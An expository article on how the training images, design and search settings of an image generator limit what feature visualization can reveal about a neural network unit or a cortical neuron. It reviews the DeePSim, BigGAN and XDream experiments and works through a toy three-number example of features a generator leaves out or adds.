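# How a generator's training images limit what feature visualization can show about a unit

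## How a generator is used to find the image a unit prefers

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what a single part of a vision system, called a unit, responds to. The system may be an artificial neural network, such as one that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, or an animal's visual cortex. In a network, a unit may be one neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image), or one of the network's outputs. In a brain, it is a recording site. A unit's response to an image is measured as a number, which is an activation in a network or a firing rate in a brain. Researchers call the image that yields the highest number the unit's preferred image and treat it as evidence about what the unit detects.

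Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea of finding the image a unit prefers to a 1950s experiment. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. One can do something similar with an artificial network by running a large collection of photographs through it and keeping the few that activate a unit most. But the collection may not contain the image that would activate the unit most, and a photograph often shows several things at once. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

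To find what a unit prefers, researchers can build images from scratch, often by searching among the pictures a trained image generator can produce. These pictures are usually much easier to recognize than the ones older methods gave. But a generator learns from a particular collection of photographs, so it may be unable to draw what the unit prefers, and it may add things the unit does not respond to. Researchers disagree about how serious this is.

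### Searching over pixels

Write $f(x)$ for the unit's response to an image $x$. Activation maximization is the search for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

the image with the highest response among all images. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. The usual procedure starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would change the response, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

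$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Gradient ascent uses the same calculus that trains a network, but the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. The unit's response usually has many separate peaks, so gradient ascent can only aim for a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes in restating the method.

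The researcher also has to decide what $f$ measures. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* lists the common choices: one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer, or a class output before or after the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The choice between scores and probabilities matters because an image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to activate the "impala" output strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such an image may not show anything specific to the hartebeest unit. Maximizing the probability instead favours images that activate one unit without activating the units for similar classes.

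Without further constraints, the pixel search tends to return images that people can't recognize. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. CaffeNet classifies the resulting image as a bell pepper, but a person sees fine-grained noise. This happens largely because there are so many possible images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and almost all ways of setting them look nothing like a photograph. A classifier learns from photographs, so nothing in its training limits how strongly its units respond to patterns that photographs never contain. A search that looks only for a high response can easily end up with one of these patterns.

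The first remedy was to maximize $f(x) - R(x)$, where $R$ is a hand-designed penalty for looking unnatural. Some versions penalize extreme intensities or differences between neighbouring pixels, and others blur or jitter the image between steps. These measures helped, but according to Nguyen and colleagues most of them reproduce only the local statistics of photographs. The bell pepper search, for example, would return several bits of pepper scattered over the image instead of one pepper. They suggest that pixel-by-pixel changes may be partly to blame, because adding another patch of shiny green skin is an easier way to raise the response than coordinating changes across the whole image. The problem persists with newer networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still describes the output of current methods as often unrecognizable and full of repetitive patterns.

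### Searching over a generator's codes

An image generator is a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, proposed to leave the pixels alone and search over the code:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in Z} f(G(z)),$$

where $Z$ is the set of codes that the search allows. At each step the code goes through the generator, the resulting image goes through the network that contains the unit, and the gradient of the response runs back through both networks to the code. The weights of both stay fixed. A small change to one number in the code typically changes many pixels at once and in a coordinated way, so the search can alter a whole pepper instead of a speck of it. In their version Nguyen and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty on the size of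 the code (0.005 times its length) and clipped each number to a fixed range.

The set of all images that the generator produces from the allowed codes is its range, $G(Z)$. Maximizing over codes amounts to maximizing over the range, which gives

$$\max_{z \in Z} f(G(z)) \;=\; \max_{x \in G(Z)} f(x) \;\le\; \max_{x} f(x).$$

The inequality needs no assumption about the unit or about the generator. Every $G(z)$ is itself an image, so whatever response a code search reaches, the same image was already available to the search over all images. The two maxima are equal only when the range contains an image that is among the unit's best. (If the range comes arbitrarily close to such an image without containing it, the difference is of no practical interest.)

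The inequality holds for the true maxima, which actual searches don't reliably find. A pixel search may get stuck at a low local maximum while a code search, whose space is smaller and better organized, reaches a higher activation. So a code search that beats a pixel search on some unit doesn't contradict the inequality or show that the generator can produce what the unit prefers.

A hand-made penalty lowers the score of odd-looking images but leaves every image reachable, so a strong enough response from the unit can outweigh it. A search that uses a generator cannot reach any image outside the generator's range, however strongly the unit would respond to it. Researchers call the generator a learned prior because it acquires a preference for certain images in training, which then shapes the search.

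Neurons in a brain need a different search method because nobody can compute the gradient of a firing rate. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used an evolutionary algorithm with macaque monkeys. They started from 30 codes, showed the monkey each resulting image for 100 milliseconds, and recorded the unit's mean firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The algorithm used these rates as scores to propose a new batch of codes, and the process was repeated for 10 to 60 batches. The inequality still holds, because it depends on the set of images and not on how that set is searched. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) avoids the generator altogether for human brain scans. It fits a model to predict the scanner's signal from the activations of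 an ordinary vision network and then maximizes the predicted signal, so the picture depends on how good the model is.

### The generators

The generator that Nguyen and colleagues used belongs to the DeePSim family, which Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, developed for a different purpose. They wanted to rebuild a photograph from the activations it causes inside a classifier. The best-known member of the family works from fc6, the sixth layer of the AlexNet classifier, of which CaffeNet is a close variant. A photograph $x$ goes through the classifier, and the 4,096 activations at fc6 become the code, $E(x)$. The generator turns the code back into an image, and training adjusts the generator to make a weighted sum of three errors small:

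$$\lambda_{img}\,\|G(E(x)) - x\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_{feat}\,\|C(G(E(x))) - C(x)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_{adv}\,\log D(G(E(x))).$$

The first term compares the rebuilt image with the photograph pixel by pixel. The second compares their features in a comparator $C$, a trained network whose features respond to edges and textures but change little when a detail shifts slightly. The third uses a discriminator $D$, a network trained alongside the generator to distinguish photographs from generated images. $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a photograph, and the term is small when this estimate is high for the generated image.

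Dosovitskiy and Brox removed terms one at a time to see what each contributes. With the pixel term alone, the generator averages over all the places a detail might have been, and the images come out blurred. Adding the discriminator makes them sharp, but the objects in them are no longer the ones in the photograph. Removing only the discriminator makes the images very noisy. Removing only the pixel term causes some artifacts at the borders and less stable training, but the method still works.

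During training, this generator only receives codes that come from photographs. A later search can try other codes, including combinations of fc6 activations that no photograph causes. The generator's output for those codes is hard to predict from its training, and it tends to look more like texture than like objects. Each code has 4,096 numbers, but Wang and Ponce estimate that only about 500 directions in code space visibly change the image.

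BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design in which the discriminator does all the work that the three terms share in DeePSim. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained it on ImageNet. The generator receives random numbers and a class, such as a breed of dog, and learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from ImageNet photographs of that class. The version that Wang and Ponce used, BigGAN-deep, has a code of 256 numbers. Half of them stand for the class, and a search can move smoothly between classes by changing these. The other 128 control the variation within a class, such as pose, size and viewing angle. (The original BigGAN used between 120 and 160 numbers for this second part, depending on the resolution.)

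DeePSim's training penalizes it for every training photograph it fails to reconstruct. BigGAN's training never compares a generated image with a particular photograph, so BigGAN can leave out whole kinds of picture as long as the images it does produce pass for real. Testing whether it can reconstruct a given picture is therefore informative. Brock and colleagues found it better at generating dogs, which are numerous in ImageNet and recognizable mostly by texture, than crowds, which are rarer and have more large-scale structure.

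StyleGAN is a GAN with a different internal design, and its best-known version draws only human faces. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of face photographs they assembled. An eight-layer mapping network turns a code of 512 numbers into a second list of 512 numbers. This second list sets the strength of the image features at every layer of the generator, from coarse layers that control pose and face shape to fine ones that control colour and skin texture. Separate random noise sets details such as where individual hairs fall. Karras and colleagues also use a schematic example to explain how a gap in the training photographs becomes a gap in the codes. If the collection contains long-haired women and short-haired men but no long-haired men, a generator that matches it can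 have no code for a long-haired man, so training bends the map from codes to images until that combination disappears from the code space. The second list does not have to follow the same distribution as the codes and can undo much of the bending, so a search over it may not have the same limits as a search over the codes.

Diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, are trained to remove noise that has been added to photographs in varying amounts. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, often guided by a text description. A search for the image a unit prefers can adjust that description. *DEXTER* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. It keeps the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and uses gradients from the classifier's response to adjust a learned prompt until the generated image strongly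 activates the chosen neurons. Such diffusion models are trained on far broader collections of images than ImageNet, but the search can only find images that the model generates from a prompt, and a unit may well respond to a pattern that no prompt produces.

### What restricts the range

A generator's training images, its design and the settings of the search all restrict the range of images that can be found, and their effects are easy to confuse when one has only the final picture.

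The effect of the training images is most obvious when the collection is narrow. A generator trained only on faces has not learned to produce bridges. The effect is less obvious when the collection is broad but lopsided, as with BigGAN's dogs and crowds, or when it includes all the parts of a combination but never the parts together.

The architecture and the training objective can change the pictures even when the training images stay the same. Dosovitskiy and Brox got blurred, noisy or sharp reconstructions from the same ImageNet photographs, depending on which terms they kept in the objective. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues visualized units of the same network with four DeePSim generators, all trained on ImageNet. The generators differed in which layer of the classifier supplied the code (the third, fifth, sixth or seventh). Codes from the third and fifth layers typically led to the same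 fragment repeated many times, while codes from the sixth and seventh gave images with a coherent overall structure. They guess that each number in a lower-layer code controls only a small patch of the image, so the search has to tune the patches without any information about the whole. They add that the lower-layer codes are also much longer and may be harder to search for that reason. If the second explanation is right, part of the difference comes from the search and not from the generator's range.

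DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet, but Wang and Ponce found that BigGAN's samples were much closer to ImageNet photographs. On the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure on which lower means closer, BigGAN scored about 10, DeePSim about 197 and pink noise 380. Some of the gap between the generators may come from the sampling, because Wang and Ponce drew the DeePSim codes from a bell curve centred on zero, whereas the fc6 activations in training are never negative. Still, the training photographs are unlikely to explain such a large gap, since both generators learned from the same source. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the two also differ in architecture, objective and features, and that they did not isolate which of these matters for neurons.

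Finally, the researcher sets limits on the codes. Brock and colleagues describe a "truncation trick" for BigGAN, which redraws any random number in the code whose size exceeds a threshold. They tried thresholds from 2 down to 0.04. Lower thresholds give better-looking individual images but less variety, until every image of a class approaches one typical picture. A search that keeps its codes near zero therefore covers only part of the generator's range and may miss lower-quality images that the unit responds to more. The search settings can also favor good-looking images. Nguyen and colleagues chose the size penalty, the learning rate and the number of steps to get the highest-quality images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognizable it is.

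### An example with three numbers

A toy case shows what a restricted range does to the answer. Let an image consist of three numbers $(a, b, c)$, where $a^2 + b^2$ is at most 1 and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. One may think of $a$ as the amount of curved edge in the picture, $b$ as the amount of orange, and $c$ as the amount of grass in the background. The unit responds

$$f(a, b, c) = 3a + 4b.$$

The unit responds to curves, somewhat more to orange, and not at all to grass. Its highest possible response is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, which it reaches at $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.8$ with any value of $c$.

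If the generator can only draw images of the form $(a, 0, 0)$, the response is $3a$, the search returns $(1, 0, 0)$, and the score is 3. This image contains only the curve feature, even though the unit responds most to orange. Orange is an *omitted feature*, meaning that the unit responds to it but the generator cannot draw it.

A different generator draws only images of the form $(0, b, 1)$. The search returns $(0, 1, 1)$, with a score of 4. This time the curve is the omitted feature. The image also contains the maximum amount of grass, but only because every image this generator draws does. The grass is an *imported feature*, meaning a feature of the returned image that the generator supplied and the unit does not respond to.

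The two searches visualized the same unit, and each found the true maximum over its own range, yet the images $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ differ in every number. Someone who saw them side by side could easily think they came from two unrelated units. A higher score doesn't make an image more trustworthy, since the image that scores 4 is the one with grass added by the generator. A researcher who has only the second generator can't find out that the grass is irrelevant. Lowering $b$ lowers the response, which shows that orange matters, but the generator can't produce an image without grass for comparison.

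Limiting which codes the search tries can also lower the score. If the search tries only values of $a$ up to 0.5 with the first generator, the score falls to 1.5, even though the unit and the generator haven't changed.

An image can get a perfect score and still contain features that come from the generator rather than the unit. Suppose a third generator's training images always contained grass and orange in equal amounts, so that it draws only images of the form $(a, b, b)$, with $b$ between 0 and 1. The search with this generator returns $(0.6, 0.8, 0.8)$, which scores the full 5. The image contains everything the unit responds to, but also a good deal of grass. With a real unit, the researcher also doesn't know that the maximum is 5, so a score of 3 or 4 doesn't by itself show that anything is missing.

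## The case that the image follows the unit and not the generator

Some researchers think the problem is small if the generator is good enough. They argue that DeePSim can produce so many kinds of image that the search ends up close to what activates the unit most strongly, even when that is something odd. Nguyen and colleagues write in their survey that the generator should "faithfully portray what a target network has learned", whether or not people can recognize the result. Most of the evidence that the generator does this comes from the 2016 paper that introduced the method and from a large set of simulations that two neuroscientists published a few years later.

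Whether the structure in an image comes from the unit or the generator also mattered for a 2016 claim about classifiers. The images that Nguyen and colleagues found for CaffeNet's output units often showed a whole object in fine detail, such as a table lamp with its shade and base. They took this as evidence that the network represents the overall structure of objects even in its last layer. Three of them had earlier suggested nearly the opposite, that classifiers often ignore structure and learn only the colours or textures that set a class apart. If the generator supplied the structure, the images wouldn't be evidence for either view. To check for copying, Nguyen and colleagues compared each synthetic image with the closest training photograph of the same class, judged by pixels and by the features at each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying, but the generator could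 still have added a lampshade without copying it from a particular photograph.

### Units trained on altered photographs

To find out where the structure came from, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each learned to sort images into the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered ImageNet photographs. For the first network, they cut each photograph to be altered into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For the second, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green, which gives objects the wrong colours. For the third, they blurred the photographs. They then searched for the output units' preferred images in all three networks with the same DeePSim generator, which had learned only from unaltered photographs.

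Units for the normal classes often gave coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours. Units for the altered classes gave cut-up objects in the first network, miscoloured ones in the second and washed-out ones in the third. If the generator put whole objects, natural colours and sharp detail into every image regardless of the unit, the altered classes should have produced the same kind of image as the normal ones. Nguyen and colleagues drew the fairly careful conclusion that the prior is not the only source of these properties.

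Ten years later, Wang and Ponce still cite the scrambled and recoloured images as evidence that DeePSim can go beyond its training distribution. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a study of visual cortex that used the same kind of generator, offers a reason. An ordinary GAN is trained to turn random codes from its whole code space into images that pass for photographs, but DeePSim is trained only on codes computed from photographs, so other codes need not produce realistic images.

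*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), however, suggests that a generator of nearly the same design may map unrealistic codes back to realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues trained such a generator, added a large amount of noise to its codes, and fed the resulting images back through the classifier. The codes that came out were close to the ones they had started from. The two findings are compatible, because a search that keeps pushing a code in one direction can reach codes that random noise rarely produces. Together, they suggest that DeePSim produces unrealistic images only when the unit's response pushes the search toward them.

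In the experiment with altered classes, that push was probably very strong, because each network had to tell a cut-up brambling (a kind of finch) from an intact one, and the two classes differed only in how the parts were arranged. This training favors units that respond to cut-up birds and are suppressed by whole ones. Many units aren't trained to make such a distinction. If a unit responds to orange feathers wherever they are, a whole bird and a scrambled one activate it equally well, and the generator's biases determine which appears. The experiment doesn't cover this case, which is the one that matters for inferences such as Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a lawn mower unit responds to grass if its image contains grass. The intact birds from these networks are also weak evidence about the whole birds that CaffeNet's units gave, because the units in these networks had learned to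 distinguish intact birds from scrambled ones, which CaffeNet's units never had to do.

The altered images also stayed close to the generator's training data, since all of them started as ImageNet photographs. When a photograph is cut into quarters and rearranged, only the seams and the arrangement are new. Swapping colour channels leaves the edges and layout unchanged. Blurring only removes detail, and Dosovitskiy and Brox had found that these generators readily produce blur when part of their training objective is missing. The experiment therefore shows that DeePSim can rearrange, recolour and soften what it learned from, but not that it can draw a wiring diagram or a lattice of dots.

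Nguyen and colleagues judged these results by eye. They report no ratings from people who didn't know which unit an image belonged to, and no measure of how scrambled or blurred the images were. This probably doesn't matter for the cut-up and recoloured classes, because both effects are easy to see. The result for the blurred classes is less certain, because a search that goes badly can also produce a washed-out picture. However, the search produced sharp images for the same network's normal classes, which counts against that explanation.

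A less formal experiment supports the claim that DeePSim can combine things that don't appear together in its training photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that activate two of CaffeNet's output units at once, penalizing the difference between the two activations so that neither unit dominated. The brambling and gazelle units together produced a bird with gazelle horns, and the brambling and scuba diver units produced a bird underwater, neither of which is likely to be in ImageNet.

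### Splitting a class by pose

Many output units gave less tidy pictures than the table lamp unit. Dog units often gave patches of fur instead of a standing dog, and the school bus unit gave a bus off to one side. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether the method was failing or such images really did activate the units most strongly. For each of five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest), they moved every photograph with a standard, complete view of the object into a new class. Then they trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. For the new classes, the search returned an entire bus with wheels and windows, a standing terrier and a standing tabby. For the classes that kept the remaining photographs, it returned the same sort of untidy image as before.

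Their explanation is that the original units were trained on few standard views. Such views make up only 2% of ImageNet's photographs for the school bus, 3% for the tabby, 4% for the terrier, 6% for the hartebeest and 18% for the cup. Among five classes that had produced complete objects from the start, the share ranged from 19% for the joystick to 49% for the brambling. The cup and the joystick have nearly the same share, so the share of standard views can't be the whole explanation, but most of the other classes differ widely between the two groups.

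I find it hard to explain this result if the generator decides how complete an object looks.

The generator could draw a whole bus because its training photographs included some, but it drew one only for a unit that had learned from whole buses. That new bus unit was an extreme case, though. It learned from roughly 26 photographs, 2% of a class of about 1,300, and Nguyen and colleagues used data augmentation (adding slightly changed copies) to bring the class up to the usual size. The unit therefore probably had an unusually definite preference. Every photograph on both sides of the split came from ImageNet, so the experiment didn't test units that prefer something ImageNet lacks.

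Nguyen and colleagues also kept the generator fixed and repeated the search every 10,000 steps as a network trained. Early on, the image for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against blue ocean. By about 300,000 steps, it had gradually changed to show the garment. Only the network had changed, so the change in the image must come from the network. Images for networks trained on a tenth or a quarter of ImageNet looked worse than those for the fully trained network, but people could still recognize them. The network trained on a tenth classified only 20.2% of new photographs correctly, against 57.4% for the fully trained one. Nguyen and colleagues took the recognizable images as a sign that the generator also works for poorly trained networks. They could equally mean that the generator makes a weak unit's preference look more orderly than it is.

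### Comparisons with methods that use no generator

If the generator determined the content of the images, methods without one should give different results. Nguyen and colleagues made two comparisons with such methods for hidden units, those in the layers before the output. The first was with one of their earlier methods, which searches over pixels, starting from an average of real photographs and penalizing roughness. For a given unit, the two methods' images often showed the same feature, although the generator's had more realistic colour and texture.

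The second comparison used a network that classifies scenes. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had covered photographs one small patch at a time, recorded where this lowered a unit's activation, and asked people to name what the important regions had in common. Nguyen and colleagues ran their search on the same units and reached the same conclusions about what each detected. For one unit that people had labelled as responding to TV screens, the synthetic images also showed people on the screens. Nguyen and colleagues count this as extra information about the unit. It might be, but televisions in photographs often have people on them, and a generator could have learned that association. Showing the unit screens with and without people would reveal whether it responds to the people.

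These comparisons are good evidence that the subject of a unit's image doesn't come from the generator. They are much weaker evidence about everything else in the picture, because two methods can both produce a fountain but differ in its shape, colour and surroundings.

Photographs provide a similar check, because the synthetic images for an output unit closely resemble the validation photographs that activate it most. In their follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the cardoon, a thistle-like plant. Both the synthetic images and the top photographs for its unit are close-ups of a single plant on a green background. The researchers saw this as a shortcoming, because photographs of cardoons in general are far more varied. When they added a learned preference for realistic codes and a tiny amount of noise to the search, it produced many different compositions for the same unit,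 so close-ups weren't the only kind of image that activated it.

### Networks trained on other pictures

To see whether the ImageNet generator works for networks trained on other images, Nguyen and colleagues applied it to a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of 2.5 million photographs in 205 scene categories. The network had essentially the same architecture as CaffeNet, so the training photographs were the main difference. The generator produced clear, realistic scenes. For a network that sorts frames from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 video clips, into 101 human activities, the images were recognizable but less sharp. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations: the network was a heavily modified version of CaffeNet, and ImageNet mostly shows objects while the clips show people doing things.

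The transfer to scenes is a smaller step than it sounds, because few of the elements were new to the generator. ImageNet has a prison class, which Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 when they combined the prison and candle units, and many ImageNet photographs show an object in a room or a landscape. Their follow-up nevertheless describes ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas as new types of image that the generator never saw in training. Images for the scene network do need a different emphasis, which DeePSim can evidently provide.

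In a harder test from the follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images that would make a given caption likely. This worked in many cases, but it did not produce good images of people or giraffes, neither of which is a category in the generator's training set. Some searches produced unrecognizable images that the captioning network still scored highly. A gap in the training photographs would explain the giraffes, but Nguyen and colleagues point out other possible causes. The captioning network is easy to fool, the words of a caption may pull the search in different directions, and gradients must pass through very many layers.

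The 2016 paper acknowledged that the method draws human and animal faces badly. A lack of training photographs can't fully explain this, because ImageNet contains many dogs. Part of the problem seems to be the search. The 2016 method clipped each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations of the activations that ImageNet validation photographs cause, which the paper said substantially improved image quality. Clipping also keeps each number, though not necessarily the combination, close to what photographs can produce. In the follow-up, which used the learned preference for realistic codes, a known face-detecting unit gave several types of human face, dog faces, the windows of a house, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The last two support the view that the image follows the unit, since a generator that simply drew its favourite objects would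 hardly produce them. They also show how much of a unit's preference the earlier search could miss.

The other failure was that image quality depended on the network's architecture. Images were best for CaffeNet, whose features the generator had been trained to invert, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet, although all three networks were trained on the same photographs. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the generator suits CaffeNet in particular or whether gradients weaken as they pass through deeper networks. They called building a generator that works equally well for all architectures an open challenge.

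### Images that beat every photograph

This last failure was a serious concern for neuroscientists, who can't use gradients and don't know the brain's architecture. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested a search that needs neither. In each round, a genetic algorithm shows the unit 20 images, then makes new codes by mixing pairs of the old ones, favouring those that scored well, and changing some numbers at random. It runs for 500 rounds, or 10,000 images. Xiao and Kreiman had already helped apply the method to macaque neurons. Here they applied it to units in artificial networks, where they could also compute the response to every photograph in ImageNet.

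One example is the CaffeNet output unit for goldfish. Among 10,000 random ImageNet photographs, the highest activation was 30.67. Among all 1,431,167 photographs, it was 40.55, for a picture of a goldfish. The synthetic image reached 72.42, about 1.8 times the highest activation from a photograph.

They repeated this for about 100 units in each of four layers, in CaffeNet and five more recent architectures with up to 269 layers. In nearly every layer, the synthetic images typically beat the best ImageNet photograph. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the synthetic images didn't reliably beat even the best of 10,000 random photographs. The synthetic images also beat the photographs in all four layers of a network trained on Places.

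The generator learned from ImageNet photographs, yet it produced images that units respond to far more strongly than to those photographs, even in architectures for which the 2016 images had looked poor. This is probably the best argument for the view that the image follows the unit, because one would expect a generator that could only imitate photographs to be limited by them. DeePSim can evidently produce very effective images for these units, whatever made the 2016 images look poor.

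But the best photograph is a low bar. Write $\hat z$ for the code that the search found. Then

$$\max_{x \in \text{photographs}} f(x) \;<\; f(G(\hat z)) \;\le\; \max_{z \in Z} f(G(z)) \;\le\; \max_{x} f(x).$$

For the goldfish unit, the first two values are 40.55 and 72.42, and the other two are unknown. The unit's true maximum could be 75 or 300. Knowing that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than the photographs do doesn't narrow this down.

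A generated image can outscore every photograph and still misrepresent what the unit responds to. The toy unit from the previous section responds $3a + 4b$ to curves and orange and ignores grass. Suppose the best photograph has moderate amounts of both features, say $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$, and scores 3.5. The generator that draws only orange on grass returns $(0, 1, 1)$, which scores 4 and beats every photograph, even though the image has no curves and is full of grass.

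Xiao and Kreiman's results show that the search often misses images the generator can make that would activate a unit more. The search reached higher activations when they started it from the codes of the 20 ImageNet photographs that activated a unit most than when they started it from random codes, except in an early layer. The gain was largest for output units. In an earlier version of the work, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (2019), Xiao and Kreiman say that images with higher activations may exist.

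Noise also makes the search harder. Xiao and Kreiman added random variation to the units' responses to imitate neurons, whose responses to the same image vary. The genetic algorithm still outperformed random photographs in four of the five layers they tested, but not in CaffeNet's output layer. A disappointing image from a real neuron may therefore result from noise in the search rather than a limit on what the generator can produce.

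### Tests with a known answer

Xiao and Kreiman also tested the search on artificial units whose preferences they knew. They built the units from first-layer features of AlexNet, with a central area that raises the response and a surrounding ring that lowers it. The search returned patterns confined to the central area, and their size matched the size they had given the unit. Another unit preferred a horizontal pattern in the centre and a vertical one around it, and the search found that too. An isolated patch of stripes isn't much like an ImageNet photograph, so this is good evidence that DeePSim can produce a pattern without filling in the rest of the picture. The preferences were very simple, though, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what a unit deep in a network prefers to check the search against.

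In a second test, Xiao and Kreiman tried to recreate seven pictures: two computer renderings, a synthetic texture, an ImageNet photograph and three images from NASA and the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They judged that the generator could produce all seven at least approximately. The genetic algorithm, guided only by a measure of distance from the target, also found recognizable versions within 10,000 images. Seven pictures are a small sample, and an approximate likeness may lack the detail that a unit responds to.

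Some omissions are deliberate. On the XDream code page, willwx explains that searching over codes avoids "uninteresting noise images", such as scattered black and white dots. That is sensible for most purposes, but classifier units often respond strongly to such patterns in pixel searches, so a method that excludes them can't fully show what the units respond to.

### Changing the generator's training photographs

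The most direct way to test the effect of a generator's training photographs is to change only the photographs. Xiao and Kreiman trained a second generator with the same DeePSim design on Places instead of ImageNet, and ran both generators on CaffeNet and on the scene network. The two generators reached similar activations on both networks. If the training photographs severely limited how strongly a generator's images can activate units, the Places generator should have done noticeably worse on CaffeNet, which classifies objects.

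This comparison only covers activations, however, and similar activations don't imply similar images. When Xiao and Kreiman started the search from ten different sets of random codes within a single generator, the final activations typically varied by less than 10%, but the images differed in their pixels. In the earlier version they add that colours and shapes stayed much the same. They also blended pairs of these images by moving from one code to the other. For units in the later layers, the halfway image gave a weaker response than either end, which suggests that the search may have found separate peaks. Images from two different generators can differ more, and Wang and Ponce later found neurons that responded about equally to very different-looking images from DeePSim and BigGAN. So the Places result shows that generators trained on either set of photographs can produce images that activate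 a unit equally strongly, but not whether a researcher would draw the same conclusion about the unit from both images.

Xiao and Kreiman also compared eight DeePSim generators, each trained to invert a different layer of CaffeNet, with a search directly over pixels; their 2019 version describes the results in most detail. Generators based on the fourth layer or later mostly worked about equally well, and better than those based on the earliest layers, though the output-layer generator did somewhat worse. The pixel search did poorly except on units in the second layer, where almost every method worked.

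Pixels can represent every image that the generators can produce, so the pixel search must have scored low because it is harder. Search difficulty may also explain why the generators' scores differ. When one generator scores lower than another, it may be unable to produce the right images, or the genetic algorithm may have failed to find them in 10,000 tries. Equal scores are also ambiguous, because a generator with a wide range of images that is hard to search can score the same as one with a narrow range that is easy to search.

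All eight generators were also trained on the same ImageNet photographs and take their codes from CaffeNet. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that DeePSim may suit this kind of search unusually well because its codes are a classifier's features, which resemble those of other classifiers and, to some extent, those of the visual cortex. They propose trying generators without that connection, such as BigGAN.

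## The case that the generator's contribution cannot be separated from the unit's

Other researchers avoid trained generators altogether, because they doubt that anyone can tell afterwards which parts of an image came from the generator. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) put this most strongly in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They grant that a generator gives readable images even for large networks, but add that it makes the contributions of the network and the generator "impossible to disentangle". Later in the paper they call the two only "difficult to distinguish". They don't argue for either description, though a better experiment might separate the two contributions if doing so is only difficult.

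Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert had made the point more cautiously in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They write that a learned prior gives the most photorealistic images, but that "it may be unclear" which parts came from the network and which from the prior. They arrange the methods by how strongly each restricts the search, from an unconstrained search over pixels to picking the best images from a collection of photographs. A generator belongs near the photographs. The better it imitates them, the more a search over its codes resembles a search through the collection.

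This is a problem because researchers built images from scratch to avoid the correlations in a photograph collection, such as birds that always appear with branches. A generator trained on such photographs may have learned to draw a branch under every bird, in which case its image is no more useful than a photograph for telling which of the two the unit responds to. Görgün and colleagues repeated the objection in 2025. They consider diffusion models a promising way to produce realistic images, but only if further research can keep the models' own artifacts out.

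### Two units with the same preferred image

One can make the objection exact. Take two units, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that respond alike to every image the generator can produce:

$$f_1(G(z)) = f_2(G(z)) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

If two units respond identically to every image the generator can produce, they are the same function of the generator's input code. They have the same maxima and gradients, so a search that starts from the same code and draws the same random numbers produces the same images at every step for both units. This is also true of an evolutionary search, which uses only the responses. A longer search, a better algorithm, or even a complete record of both units' responses to every image the generator can produce would not distinguish them. The units could still respond differently to images the generator cannot produce.

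The three-number images $(a, b, c)$ from the first section, for the amounts of curved edge, orange and grass, give an example. Take the generator that always draws orange and grass in equal amounts, $(a, b, b)$, and let the units be

$$f_1 = 3a + 4b, \qquad f_2 = 3a + 4c.$$

Unit 1 is the unit described earlier, and unit 2 responds to grass instead of orange. On the generator's images, $c$ equals $b$, so both units' responses are $3a + 4b$ and the search returns $(0.6, 0.8, 0.8)$ for both. The units are easy to tell apart using other images.

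| Image | Content | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0.8) | the generator's best image | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0.8, 0) | orange alone | 3.2 | 0 |
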